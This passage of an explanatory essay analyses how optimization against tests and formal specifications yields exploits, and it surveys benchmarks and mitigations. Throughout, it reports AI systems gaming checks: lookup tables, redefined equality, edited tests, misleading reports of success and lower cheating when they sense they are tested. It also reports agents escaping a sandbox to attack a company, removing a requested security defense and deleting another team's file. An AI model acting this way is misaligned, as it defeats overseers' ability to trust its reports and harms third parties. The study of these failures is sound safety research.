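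The share of passes that are exploits rises from about 2% on the first try to about 67% after a hundred failures, even though each task's h and e stay the same. At first nearly all passes come from easy tasks, where only 1% of passes are exploits. After 100 tries the system has passed practically every easy task, so further passes come from hard tasks, where two in three are exploits. A sample of early passes would therefore greatly understate the exploit rate among late ones.

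The example assumes that hard tasks are harder to solve honestly but no harder to exploit. This assumption is reasonable for a specification as weak as the ladder puzzle's, because returning 0 takes no more skill when the puzzle is difficult. If e were also 200 times lower on the hard tasks, the share would stay at 1% no matter how long the system searched.

The rule for choosing among passes matters even more. Suppose the system makes all 1,000 tries and keeps the shortest program that verifies, and exploits are always shorter than honest programs. It will then return an exploit whenever at least one of the tries produced one. On an easy task the probability of that is

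1 − 0.998^1000 ≈ 0.86,

compared with 0.01 if the system keeps the first pass. With a second objective like this, more search makes a gap much more dangerous even on a single task.

#### What happens in real searches

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) documented a search that discarded a genuine program in favor of a fake one. The researchers asked coding agents to build 30 programs, ranging from a JSON parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could run visible tests, each covering a single feature. Hidden tests then checked whether the features worked together, as the written description required. The researchers measured the difference between the shares of visible and hidden tests that each program passed.

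One task was to build a C compiler. A search method called AIDE, which branches out from its best candidate so far, produced a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The same search produced a program built around a 2,900-line table of precomputed outputs for the visible test programs. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. AIDE selected this second program because it had the higher visible score.

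Across all the tasks, the typical gap between visible and hidden scores stayed above zero throughout the search, and the largest gaps often grew as the search went on. No search method was consistently the safest. AIDE gave one coding agent its best hidden scores and another its widest gap. These searches maximized the fraction of tests passed, so a higher score was always possible until every visible test passed. A search that stops at the first verified program has no score to keep raising.

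The formula also assumes that tries are independent. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) provide evidence in *ImpossibleBench* that they often aren't. They altered tests in existing coding benchmarks to contradict the task description, and told models to follow the description. No honest program can pass, so h is zero and every pass is a cheat. On one set of tasks, letting models resubmit after a failure raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%. Ten independent tries with a 33% chance each would have produced at least one cheat 98% of the time. Whether a model cheats evidently depends much more on the model and the task than on luck, so the invented example may overstate the effect of trying again.

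Cheating can spread when attempts share information. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 AI agents, who were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. When the shared record of submissions was empty, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Among agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

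In a search like this, e rises as soon as one attempt finds an exploit. Some program searches show a model the best earlier candidates, which would presumably spread an exploit of a weak specification as efficiently as a good idea. Running the attempts separately would avoid this, but it would also keep good ideas from spreading.

### More training

Training changes h and e themselves. In the idealized result for a pass/fail reward with a KL penalty, training multiplies both by the same factor, so e/(h + e) stays the same. Real training can raise e faster than h, as it probably did for LongCat-Flash-Prover.

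In the classic study of this question, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents with nine flawed numerical proxy rewards across four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to an epidemic, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They varied the agents' *optimization power*, defined as the range of policies an agent can effectively search, by changing the size of the neural network, the length of training, the precision of the agent's actions and the quality of its observations.

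In Riverraid, the true reward was for staying alive while flying smoothly, and the proxy gave too little weight to smoothness. Longer training at first increased both the proxy and the true reward. After that, the proxy kept rising while the true reward fell, much as in the reward-model experiments of Gao and colleagues.

For language models, Zhao and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark by Thaman in which reinforcement learning raised the rate of exploits from 0.6% to 13.9%. That is a large increase in e, but we can't tell how much to trust a pass without also knowing how h changed. If h had risen by the same factor, the share of passes that were exploits would be unchanged.

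### Greater ability

A more capable model may be better at solving tasks, better at exploiting them, or both. On the hard tasks in the invented example, 67% of passes are exploits. If a better model is ten times as likely to pass honestly and no more likely to exploit the task, exploits fall to 17% of passes. If both chances rise tenfold, the share stays at 67%, but each try is ten times as likely to produce an exploit. If only the chance of an exploit rises tenfold, the share reaches 95%.

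The effect of a model's ability on this ratio probably depends on the gap in the specification. Weak models can already exploit very weak specifications, such as those a program can satisfy by returning default values. Greater ability can't make these exploits much easier to find, but it can make honest solutions more common. When a specification is nearly right, finding the remaining gap and proving that a program exploiting it meets the specification may take considerable skill. Better models should therefore reduce the danger from crude gaps and increase the danger from subtle ones.

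#### Sudden thresholds

Pan and colleagues found evidence of this second effect. The true reward fell under five of their nine proxies. Under four of those five, it fell suddenly as the networks grew, and the agents' behavior changed too.

In one case, an agent drives a car that has to merge onto a highway full of simulated human drivers. The goal is a short average commute, but the proxy is the average speed of all the cars. Agents with small networks merged, which slowed the highway slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped on the ramp and stayed there. The many cars on the highway no longer had to brake, so the average speed rose, but the average commute got longer because the stopped car never arrived.

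Greater ability wasn't always harmful. In the game Riverraid, when the proxy rewarded surviving with as little shooting as possible, larger networks generally flew better and also scored more points, which were the true reward.

With a pass/fail specification, the outcome in the merging example would depend on the required speed. If ordinary merging met the requirement, an agent that merged would gain nothing by stopping. If only blocking the ramp met it, small networks would fail and larger ones would pass by blocking. Exploits can therefore appear suddenly with a verifier too, because e can be zero until an optimizer is good enough to find the exploit. Bugs in proof checkers may be an example, if Breitner is right that the two bugs behind the false Collatz "disproof" surfaced when AI models became able to find them.

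#### Conflicting evidence from coding agents

In *SpecBench*, models of all strengths passed nearly every visible test. Stronger models, as measured by the general knowledge test MMLU, had smaller gaps between their visible and hidden test results, but even the best models had some gap.

However, this measure mixes exploitation with ordinary incompetence. Zhao and colleagues report that deliberate exploits like the lookup table were rare. More often, an agent wrote features that worked separately but not together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its code for grouping rows couldn't use columns from a joined table. Stronger models make fewer mistakes of this kind, so the trend is good evidence that ability raises h, but it is little evidence about e.

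The benefit may also disappear if people respond to better models by giving them bigger jobs. In *SpecBench*, the 90th percentile of the gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. The worst gap was 21 points on programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points on programs over 25,000 lines. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation, and some small tasks also had large gaps. Formal specifications of large systems have a similar problem, because the number of ways a system's parts can interact grows much faster than the number of parts.

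Models cannot pass *ImpossibleBench* honestly, so their pass rate is the rate of exploits. Zhong and colleagues concluded that more capable models generally cheated more. GPT-5, the strongest model they tested, cheated on 76% of one set of altered software repairs but only 2.9% of a set of shorter programming problems. But the newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7 despite being more capable.

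More recent results are just as divided. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on 81% of conflicting software tasks. But *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), which tested eight models for cheating on 20 tasks, reports that Anthropic's recent models no longer show the reward hacking that users had complained about in earlier ones.

These studies also report conflicting effects of task difficulty. Models in *ImpossibleBench* cheated more on altered versions of easy tasks, while in *Coding or Cheating?* more models tended to try cheating on the harder tasks. Both findings may be right. In *ImpossibleBench* no version of a task has an honest solution, so difficulty mostly affects how long a model needs to understand the code well enough to cheat. When an honest solution exists but is hard to find, difficulty also makes cheating more attractive.

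The formula requires counts of both honest passes and cheats on the same tasks, which few studies report. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) reports both for 23 tasks that involve attacking computer systems. Under the ordinary prompt, 78 of the 210 passes (37%) were cheats. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest pass rate, but 11 of its 19 passes (58%) were cheats. GPT-5.4 passed only ten tasks and cheated on eight of them (80%). A pass by the most successful model was therefore less trustworthy than the average pass, but a pass by the less successful GPT-5.4 was even less trustworthy.

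The extreme case is a chess experiment by Palisade Research in which a model can't win honestly. Ward (2026) summarizes the results in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*. OpenAI's o3 hacked the game's environment in 88% of its runs against a strong chess engine and never won a normal game, while the earlier o1-preview attempted a hack in 36% of its runs. The stronger model cheated more, but it was still far too weak to win honestly.

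#### The strongest models of late 2026

The newest broad comparison is Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026. It measures how often 20 models cheat in 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports most of the range:

| Model or group | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
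| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

In this table, cheating doesn't simply increase with ability. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are among the most capable public models, and they cheated in very few runs. But this doesn't show that ability makes models honest, because the seven lowest rates all belong to models from OpenAI and Anthropic and may reflect how those companies train their models. The rates are also quite uncertain, with the interval for Claude Opus 5.5 running from 1.2% to 7.8%.

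Low rates in tests may also partly reflect a model's awareness of being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that invited cheating, saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice describes the work as very tentative, and this comparison used only one environment. If the effect is general, though, measurements of e will become less reliable as models improve.

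### From tests and rewards to proofs

Almost all of this evidence concerns tests or numerical rewards. Some of the exploits have close counterparts in formal verification, and one important kind does not:

| Exploit against tests | Counterpart against a verifier |
|---|---|
| Store the right outputs for the tested inputs | None, if the specification covers every input |
| Edit the tests | Edit the specification |
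| Redefine equality so that a comparison always succeeds | Redefine a term that appears in the theorem |
| Satisfy a test that contradicts the task description | Satisfy a postcondition that contradicts the description |
| Get past two tests that contradict each other | Assume something without proof, because the specification is infeasible |
| Build features that work separately but not together | Leave out any joint behavior that the specification doesn't require |

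The lookup table that passed 97% of the compiler tests would fail verification against a specification that described the correct output for every C program. So would programs that recognize a particular test and treat it specially, a common form of cheating by OpenAI's models in *ImpossibleBench*. A model could therefore probably exploit a sound verifier with a good specification less often than it exploits tests.

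Some other tricks carry over almost directly from code tests to formal proofs. In one *ImpossibleBench* task, a test required the same error code to equal two different strings. GPT-5 defined a new type of value that compares as equal to any string, so both checks passed. LongCat-Flash-Prover used much the same trick when it changed the meaning of terms in theorems. An integrity audit can catch tricks like these.

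No published study seems to have held a set of formal specifications fixed, varied the strength of the model or the search, and counted how many of the verified programs were exploits. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) comes closest for model strength. It compared several models on fixed specifications, and at least one model produced a verified program for 82.2% of the Dafny tasks, 44.2% of the Verus tasks and 26.8% of the Lean tasks. But it reports only whether programs verified, so a higher rate could mean that a model is better at solving the tasks or better at exploiting them. Vamshi and Yang varied the amount of search and found more proofs with hidden assumptions when they allowed more attempts, but those proofs exploited a flaw in older Lean automation, not the theorems.

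The missing experiment wouldn't be difficult. Silva and colleagues have already certified thousands of specifications as weak, and many of the underlying puzzles have known answers. Researchers could give the same specifications to models of different strengths, allow each between one and a thousand tries, and run every verified program on hidden inputs. That would measure h and e directly. It would be especially useful to include specifications with only a small omission, because greater ability seems most likely to raise e on those.

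### How much harm an exploit can do

A sound proof does limit the harm. However strong the optimizer, a verified program's output can be no worse than the worst member of A(x), the set of outputs the specification allows for input x. Tests provide no such limit, because they don't constrain what a program does with untested inputs.

A stronger optimizer may still find worse members of that set. Suppose the specification for an encryption program requires only that decryption recover the original message. A program that leaves the message unchanged satisfies it, but anyone who looks at the output will notice. A program that scrambles the message in a way an outsider can easily undo also satisfies it. That program is harder to write and prove correct, and people are more likely to use it.

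The limit applies only to what the specification describes. It doesn't cover running time or memory use if the model omits them, or anything an agent does while looking for a program. The second omission has already mattered. In July 2026, according to Faisal, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board as they looked for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer. A weaker system might have pursued a higher score just as hard, but it couldn't have broken into another company to get one.

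In milder cases, agents also damaged things that the check didn't cover. Biyani and Dvijotham describe an agent that had to satisfy a corrupted test for a website's login code. The agent removed a defense against session hijacking that it had been explicitly asked to preserve, and reported that all tests passed. In one of the Gray Swan scenarios, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using.

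More capable models could therefore exploit gaps less often and still be more dangerous. If a new model exploits gaps a tenth as often as the old one but does 20 times as much harm each time, the expected harm doubles. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports signs that models' reach is growing. In simulated cybersecurity evaluations with its cyber safeguards off, GPT-6 Astra took unauthorized attack actions more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5.

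Harm also depends on whether the model discloses what it did. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave 44 model versions coding tasks in which one test contradicted the specification. It estimates that the final report disclosed the conflict to the user in 83% of honest episodes but only 51% of cheating ones. A user who learns of the conflict can fix the test and reject the program. When the specification is weak, there may be no conflict to report, because the exploit meets every written requirement.

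### Understanding the intent and acting on it

One reply to these worries is that better models can infer what people mean. A language model can read the description, recognize that the specification is too weak, and still solve the puzzle as intended, whereas a program search that tries the shortest code first has no information about what a ladder is.

There is good evidence for the first part of this reply. Biyani and Dvijotham built a system in which a model writes a Lean specification from a task description. On 187 small programming tasks from VERINA, 180 of the model-written specifications (96.3%) were proved equivalent in Lean to the human-written ones. They also had a person review 60 specifications for larger software tasks, 15 from each of four models. All 15 from Claude Fable 5 and all 15 from Claude Opus 5 were faithful to the task, compared with 12 from GPT-5.6 Sol and 10 from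 the open-weight model Kimi K3. The sample is small, and the reviewer looked only at specifications that had already led to a successful proof, but current models can clearly work out much of what people intend.

The counterargument is that a model can understand a goal without pursuing it. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote mostly faithful specifications in that review, yet it cheated on 81% of conflicting tasks. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) tested this difference more directly. GPT-5.6 never endorsed taking a shortcut when asked about 200 workplace-style dilemmas, but it cheated in 86% of 120 episodes when given impossible coding tasks.

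In these tasks, passing the tests conflicts with doing what people asked, whereas an honest program also satisfies a weak specification. A model with even a slight preference for doing the job properly can therefore act on it and still pass, as the model in the SWE-Proof episode did when it kept the operations that its specification didn't require. This makes cheating rates of 80% or more a poor guide to how often models would exploit a weak specification when they can solve the task. The rates are more relevant when the model can't find an honest proof, or when the specification contradicts what people want.

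Training may also weaken such a preference, because a pass/fail reward doesn't protect it. Understanding exactly what people wanted can even help a model exploit the specification, because gaps are then easier to find.

Instructions can greatly change how often a model cheats without changing its ability. Zhong and colleagues gave models four versions of a prompt for the shorter programming problems. GPT-5 cheated on 92% of the impossible tasks under the loosest prompt, which told it to follow the specification and pass all the tests, and on 1% under the strictest, which told it to stop and explain any flawed test. The choice of prompt did not significantly affect performance on the original, solvable problems. The strict prompt was less effective with o3, which still cheated on 33% of the tasks.

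On the larger software tasks, where GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time even with strict instructions, the researchers also let models end a task by flagging it for a human. That reduced GPT-5's cheating rate to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but it had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

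## Ways to narrow the gap or limit the optimization

Strict prompts and an option to flag flawed tasks both rely on the model's cooperation. Changing the specification, adding checks or reducing the amount of search works to some degree even on an optimizer that exploits every gap it finds.

### Specifications stricter than the intent

A specification can close its gap by excluding every bad output, even if that also excludes some good ones. A(x) is then a subset of I(x) for every permitted input x, but the two sets don't have to be equal.

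This reduces e, the chance that a try produces an exploit, to zero, so no passes are exploits no matter how long the search runs or how capable the model is. It usually also lowers h, the chance of an honest pass, because some programs that people would have accepted now fail.

A property such as "never writes outside its memory" can be enforced with little loss. Suppose a program owns 100 memory cells, numbered 0 to 99, and a rule lets it write to a cell only after checking that the cell's number is in that range. No program that follows the rule can write outside its memory. The rule also rejects a harmless program that always writes to cell 5 without checking, but the programmer can add the check, which slows the program slightly. Deng and Namjoshi's cautious version of dead store elimination makes a similar trade by keeping writes it could safely have removed.

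This removes the Goodhart effect for only one property. A program that stays within its memory can still return wrong answers, just as the non-conflicting maze controller could trap an obstacle that needed to recharge.

A strict specification for "does no harm" is much harder to write. A commenter on Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* explains that a proof can show that a C program has no buffer overflows, because the program's memory is part of the model. But the program might send a series of ordinary requests that happens to trigger an unknown bug in a database server on the internet, and ruling that out would take a model of every system the program could reach. A rule that the program must not affect anything would be strict enough but would make the program useless.

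In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) nevertheless propose extending such guarantees to AI systems that act in the world. Their approach combines a mathematical model of the world, a safety specification stated in terms of that model, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification or bounds the probability of a violation. They argue that tests alone can't justify high confidence in a very capable system, because testers may miss a serious failure. They concede that "harm" is vague and depends on many facts about the world, and that a proxy for it may fail once a system optimizes the proxy. One of their answers is a "conservative" specification, which is sufficient but not necessary for safety. They also want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that it gains nothing by optimizing further.

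Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, objects in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that this only moves the problem, because someone now has to show that the world model matches reality. The talk discusses a proposal that DNA synthesis machines should prove each sequence safe for humans, which Hatfield-Dodds considers far beyond current science. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post by a co-author of the original proposal, contends that the model can be inexact as long as it is cautious. For example, a machine could refuse any sequence whose proteins might help a virus enter human cells. The post acknowledges that this would also block some helpful gene therapies, and that the approach doesn't suit chatbots. This is a good answer where people can list the ways harm might occur, but a strict rule about one of them doesn't prevent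 the others.

The same post suggests a way to limit how much information a capable system could hide in a verified answer. If a proof shows that the answer is the only one the specification permits, the system can only give that answer or decline. This choice carries at most one bit, whereas a choice among 1,024 permitted answers could carry ten. DafnyCert's certificates of strength establish this kind of uniqueness for Dafny methods, though the one permitted answer may still be wrong.

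### Looking for faults before optimizing

Developers can also search a specification for weaknesses before they train a model against it. DafnyCert's mutation search automatically certified weaknesses in 3,055 of the 3,323 weak specifications in its study. Silva and colleagues also identified a smaller set of alterations that generates only 22.7% as many altered programs and still exposed 91.6% of a separate sample of 2,841 weak specifications. Screening a large collection of training tasks is therefore probably practical.

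The automatic search missed 268 weak specifications. Mutation makes small changes to a working program, so it is unlikely to find an exploit that works in a completely different way. The researchers and a Claude agent found the weaknesses in those specifications, and a model of similar ability might find them during training. It would make sense to have a capable model look for exploits in each specification before training, and to repair any specification where it finds one.

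SpecGuard, the system by Biyani and Dvijotham, looks instead for contradictions between a coding task's description and its tests. One agent reads the description and the existing code, but not the tests, and writes an executable Lean specification of the intended behavior. A second agent translates the tests into Lean without judging or repairing them. A third writes a connector, which runs the specification on each tested input so that Lean can compare the output with the test's expected result. If the two differ, Lean proves that no implementation can satisfy both the specification and the translated tests.

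In one task, the description says Django, a web framework, should print years with four digits, but an altered test expects "001" for the year 1. The specification produces "0001", and Lean can prove the conflict by running the calculation. Making the two translations describe the same situation is harder. Of 99 wrong verdicts the researchers examined, 69% came from the connector between them and none from Lean's proof checking.

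Biyani and Dvijotham evaluated SpecGuard on 349 software repair tasks whose tests they had altered to contradict the description. Its best detection rate was 72.8%, with Claude Fable 5, and its best rate of formal certification was 51.1%, with GPT-5.6 Sol. They also asked GPT-5.6 Sol to judge the tasks directly, taking a majority vote over five judgments:

| Result with GPT-5.6 Sol | SpecGuard | Direct judgment |
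|---|---|---|
| Reports the conflict | 57.0% | 60.2% |
| Reports no conflict | 8.1% | 39.8% |
| Inconclusive | 34.9% | 0% |
| Reports a conflict in an unaltered task | 6.0% | 2.3% |

SpecGuard found slightly fewer conflicts than direct judgment, but it cleared far fewer broken tasks because it was often inconclusive. Withholding the inconclusive tasks as well would stop about 92% of the broken tasks, but also about 24% of the unaltered ones. Of 22 genuine conflicts from GitHub, SpecGuard reported nine, eight of them with a Lean proof. It wrongly cleared one and was inconclusive on the other twelve.

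A certificate proves only that the two translations conflict. In the review of 60 specifications described earlier, 52 were faithful to the task, two were weak and six were spurious. One certificate gave the correct verdict, but its proof had nothing to do with the test. The test required an error where the description called for none, but the specification could not represent an error, so the connector reported a mismatch regardless of what the test required.

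SpecGuard can remove tasks in which cheating is the only way to pass, but it isn't designed to find weak specifications. A specification that requires only a nonnegative answer to the ladder puzzle doesn't contradict the puzzle's description, so comparing the two wouldn't rule out the program that returns 0. SpecGuard also treats the description as trustworthy, so an attacker who can edit the description can defeat it.

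### Hidden checks and independent specifications

An optimizer can't target a check that gives it no information. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, therefore hides the cases it uses for grading. In tasks that reward speed, it generates new inputs during grading and measures correctness on some and speed on others, so a program can't store its answers during the first check and return them during the second. Some other tasks use public test suites whose answers an agent could copy, so the benchmark adds altered versions of the tests, such as Ethereum tests with different account balances. Developers who train a model against a formal specification could similarly run verified programs on hidden inputs, or check them against a second specification that never affects the reward.

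A hidden check stops being independent once people use it to decide which results to keep. Take a hard task with h = 0.001 and e = 0.002, and suppose that every honest program but only one in ten exploits satisfies the hidden check:

| Use of the hidden check | Kept programs that fail it | Kept programs that are exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Only to measure | 60% | 67% |
| To reject programs | 0% | 17% |

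Rejecting programs that fail the check helps, but one in six of the remaining programs is still an exploit, and the check can't detect these exploits because they satisfy it. If developers also train on the check, they reward such exploits and may make them more common.

Developers can optimize for a hidden check even if the model never sees it, by keeping the training run with the best hidden score or revising the reward whenever that score drops. They can save another check for a single final measurement, but that check also loses its independence if they try again after a bad result.

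Another way to narrow the gap is to combine independently written specifications. If two people write specifications that permit the sets A₁(x) and A₂(x), a program that satisfies both must return an output in both sets. For the ladder puzzle, one specification might require a nonnegative answer and the other might require enough new rungs for the climber to reach the top. Together they rule out the program that always returns 0. They still accept a program that always returns the height of the top rung, because neither requires the fewest new rungs.

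If two writers each independently omit a given requirement 10% of the time, both omit it only 1% of the time. The benefit is smaller if the description is ambiguous and both writers misread it in the same way, or if one model writes both specifications. SpecGuard hides the tests from the agent that writes the specification, so a corrupted test can't influence the specification. But the same model played all three roles in each experiment, so it could have repeated the same misreadings in each role.

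### Limiting how far optimization goes

A different approach leaves the proxy unchanged and limits how far the optimizer can depart from ordinary behavior. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed the *quantilizer*, which ranks possible actions by the proxy and picks at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution, such as the actions a human would be likely to take.

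Let base(a) be the probability of action a under the base distribution, and let c(a) ≥ 0 be the harm it does that the proxy leaves out. The quantilizer drops every action below the cutoff and divides the probabilities of those above it by q, so that they add up to 1. An action that straddles the cutoff gets only part of its share. The new probability of any action is therefore at most base(a)/q, which gives

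Σ new(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ base(a) c(a).

With q = 0.1, the expected harm is at most ten times that of the base distribution, even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), Taylor also showed that quantilizers are optimal among strategies that limit harm in this way.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee fails if the proxy can also leave out unlimited benefits. The base distribution may then look safe on average only because large benefits cancel large harms, and the quantilizer might keep the harmful actions and drop the beneficial ones. Carey tested quantilizers on two simulated control tasks and a pinball game. In all three, they did better on the true goal than agents that maximized the proxy, but they clearly beat plain imitation of human players in only one, a control task to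 which the guarantee didn't apply.

A pass/fail verifier gives outputs only two ranks, so sampling until one passes is equivalent to using a quantilizer with q = h + e, the chance of passing. The ideal result of training with a KL penalty obeys the same bound, but real training can favor exploits more strongly.

The bound is loose for hard tasks. Suppose developers know only that at most 1% of the base model's programs are harmful, and that the harmful ones that pass are the exploits:

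| Task | Chance of passing, q | Bound on the harmful share of passes | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (h = 0.2, e = 0.002) | 0.202 | 5% | 1% |
| Hard (h = 0.001, e = 0.002) | 0.003 | 333% | 67% |

A bound of 333% doesn't rule anything out. If the developers knew e exactly, the bound for the hard task would also be exact, but they would learn from it only that two-thirds of passes are exploits.

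Limiting the number of tries gives a stronger guarantee here. Each try produces an exploit with probability e, so a system that gives up after n tries returns an exploit with probability at most n × e. For ten tries at the hard task, that is at most 2%. But the system finds an honest solution only about 1% of the time, so the limit reduces harm mainly by making the system give up.

Repeated decisions also weaken the bound. An agent that uses a 0.1-quantilizer at each of five steps can make a harmful sequence of actions up to 10⁵ times as likely as under the base distribution. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do poorly in repeated games, and that the method depends strongly on the base distribution. If the base is a model that already cheats often, staying close to it offers little protection.

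### Whether every check becomes a new proxy

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), a paper by the developers of Alibaba's Qwen models, argues that every verifier is only a proxy for human intent. It concludes that no fixed reward can stay effective as models improve, so developers have to keep improving the verifier too.

The Qwen researchers tested this approach by training a model to repair software. A monitor searched the record of each attempt for signs of a shortcut, such as looking up the original fix online, and attempts with such signs earned a lower reward. At intervals, an AI reviewer examined recent attempts for new kinds of shortcut, and the researchers added recurring ones to the monitor's list. The averages over three benchmarks were:

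| Share of attempts | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests, shortcut detected | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed the tests, no shortcut detected | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| All passes | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The total pass rate fell by almost eight percentage points, so a developer who looked only at the tests would have thought the monitor made the model worse. The rise in passes without a detected shortcut is impressive, but the monitor was part of the reward and also defined success, so it was no longer an independent check. If the model had learned a shortcut that wasn't on the list, passes that used it would have counted as clean. Reviewers who played no part in the training could determine how many of the additional clean passes were genuine.

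Even if every added check is a proxy, a few checks can make the gap small when each one removes most of the remaining exploits. Suppose that on the hard task each new check removes 90% of the remaining exploits and no honest programs. Exploits then fall from 67% of passes to 17% after one check, 2% after two and 0.2% after three. Some gap always remains, but it soon matters only if the remaining exploits are extremely harmful.

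It isn't enough for the gap to shrink each time, however. Suppose the first check removes a quarter of the exploits, the second a ninth of the rest, the third a sixteenth, and so on. The fraction left after n checks is

(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9) ⋯ (1 − 1/(n + 1)²) = (n + 2) / (2(n + 1)),

which never falls below one half. Optimization can also undo the progress between checks. If training makes the surviving exploits ten times as common relative to honest passes, a check that removes 90% of them only restores the previous ratio.

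Adding a check that can only reject programs, such as an integrity audit, never makes an unacceptable program acceptable, but a check that adds points to a score can create a new incentive. When the Qwen researchers trained a model to write web pages and had an AI judge score the code and screenshots, the model learned to write ever longer code. They avoided this by using a judge that scored what happened when a program operated the page in a browser.

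Developers can also test their checks. *Multi-step SWE* added a check after each successful attack on its grading, then ran that check on both the attack and its reference solutions. This confirms that the new check closes a real gap and doesn't reject programs already known to be good.

*The Verification Horizon* also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given nontrivial property of behavior. A verifier can still be sound if it is allowed to reject some correct programs, as Dafny does, so the theorem doesn't force developers to keep adding checks forever. To guarantee that a program never writes outside its memory, a strict rule and a sound proof are enough if the checker and the model of the machine are correct. Nobody has a comparable rule for "does no harm", so developers who optimize for a proxy of it have to keep closing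 gaps in the proxy faster than the optimizer finds them.
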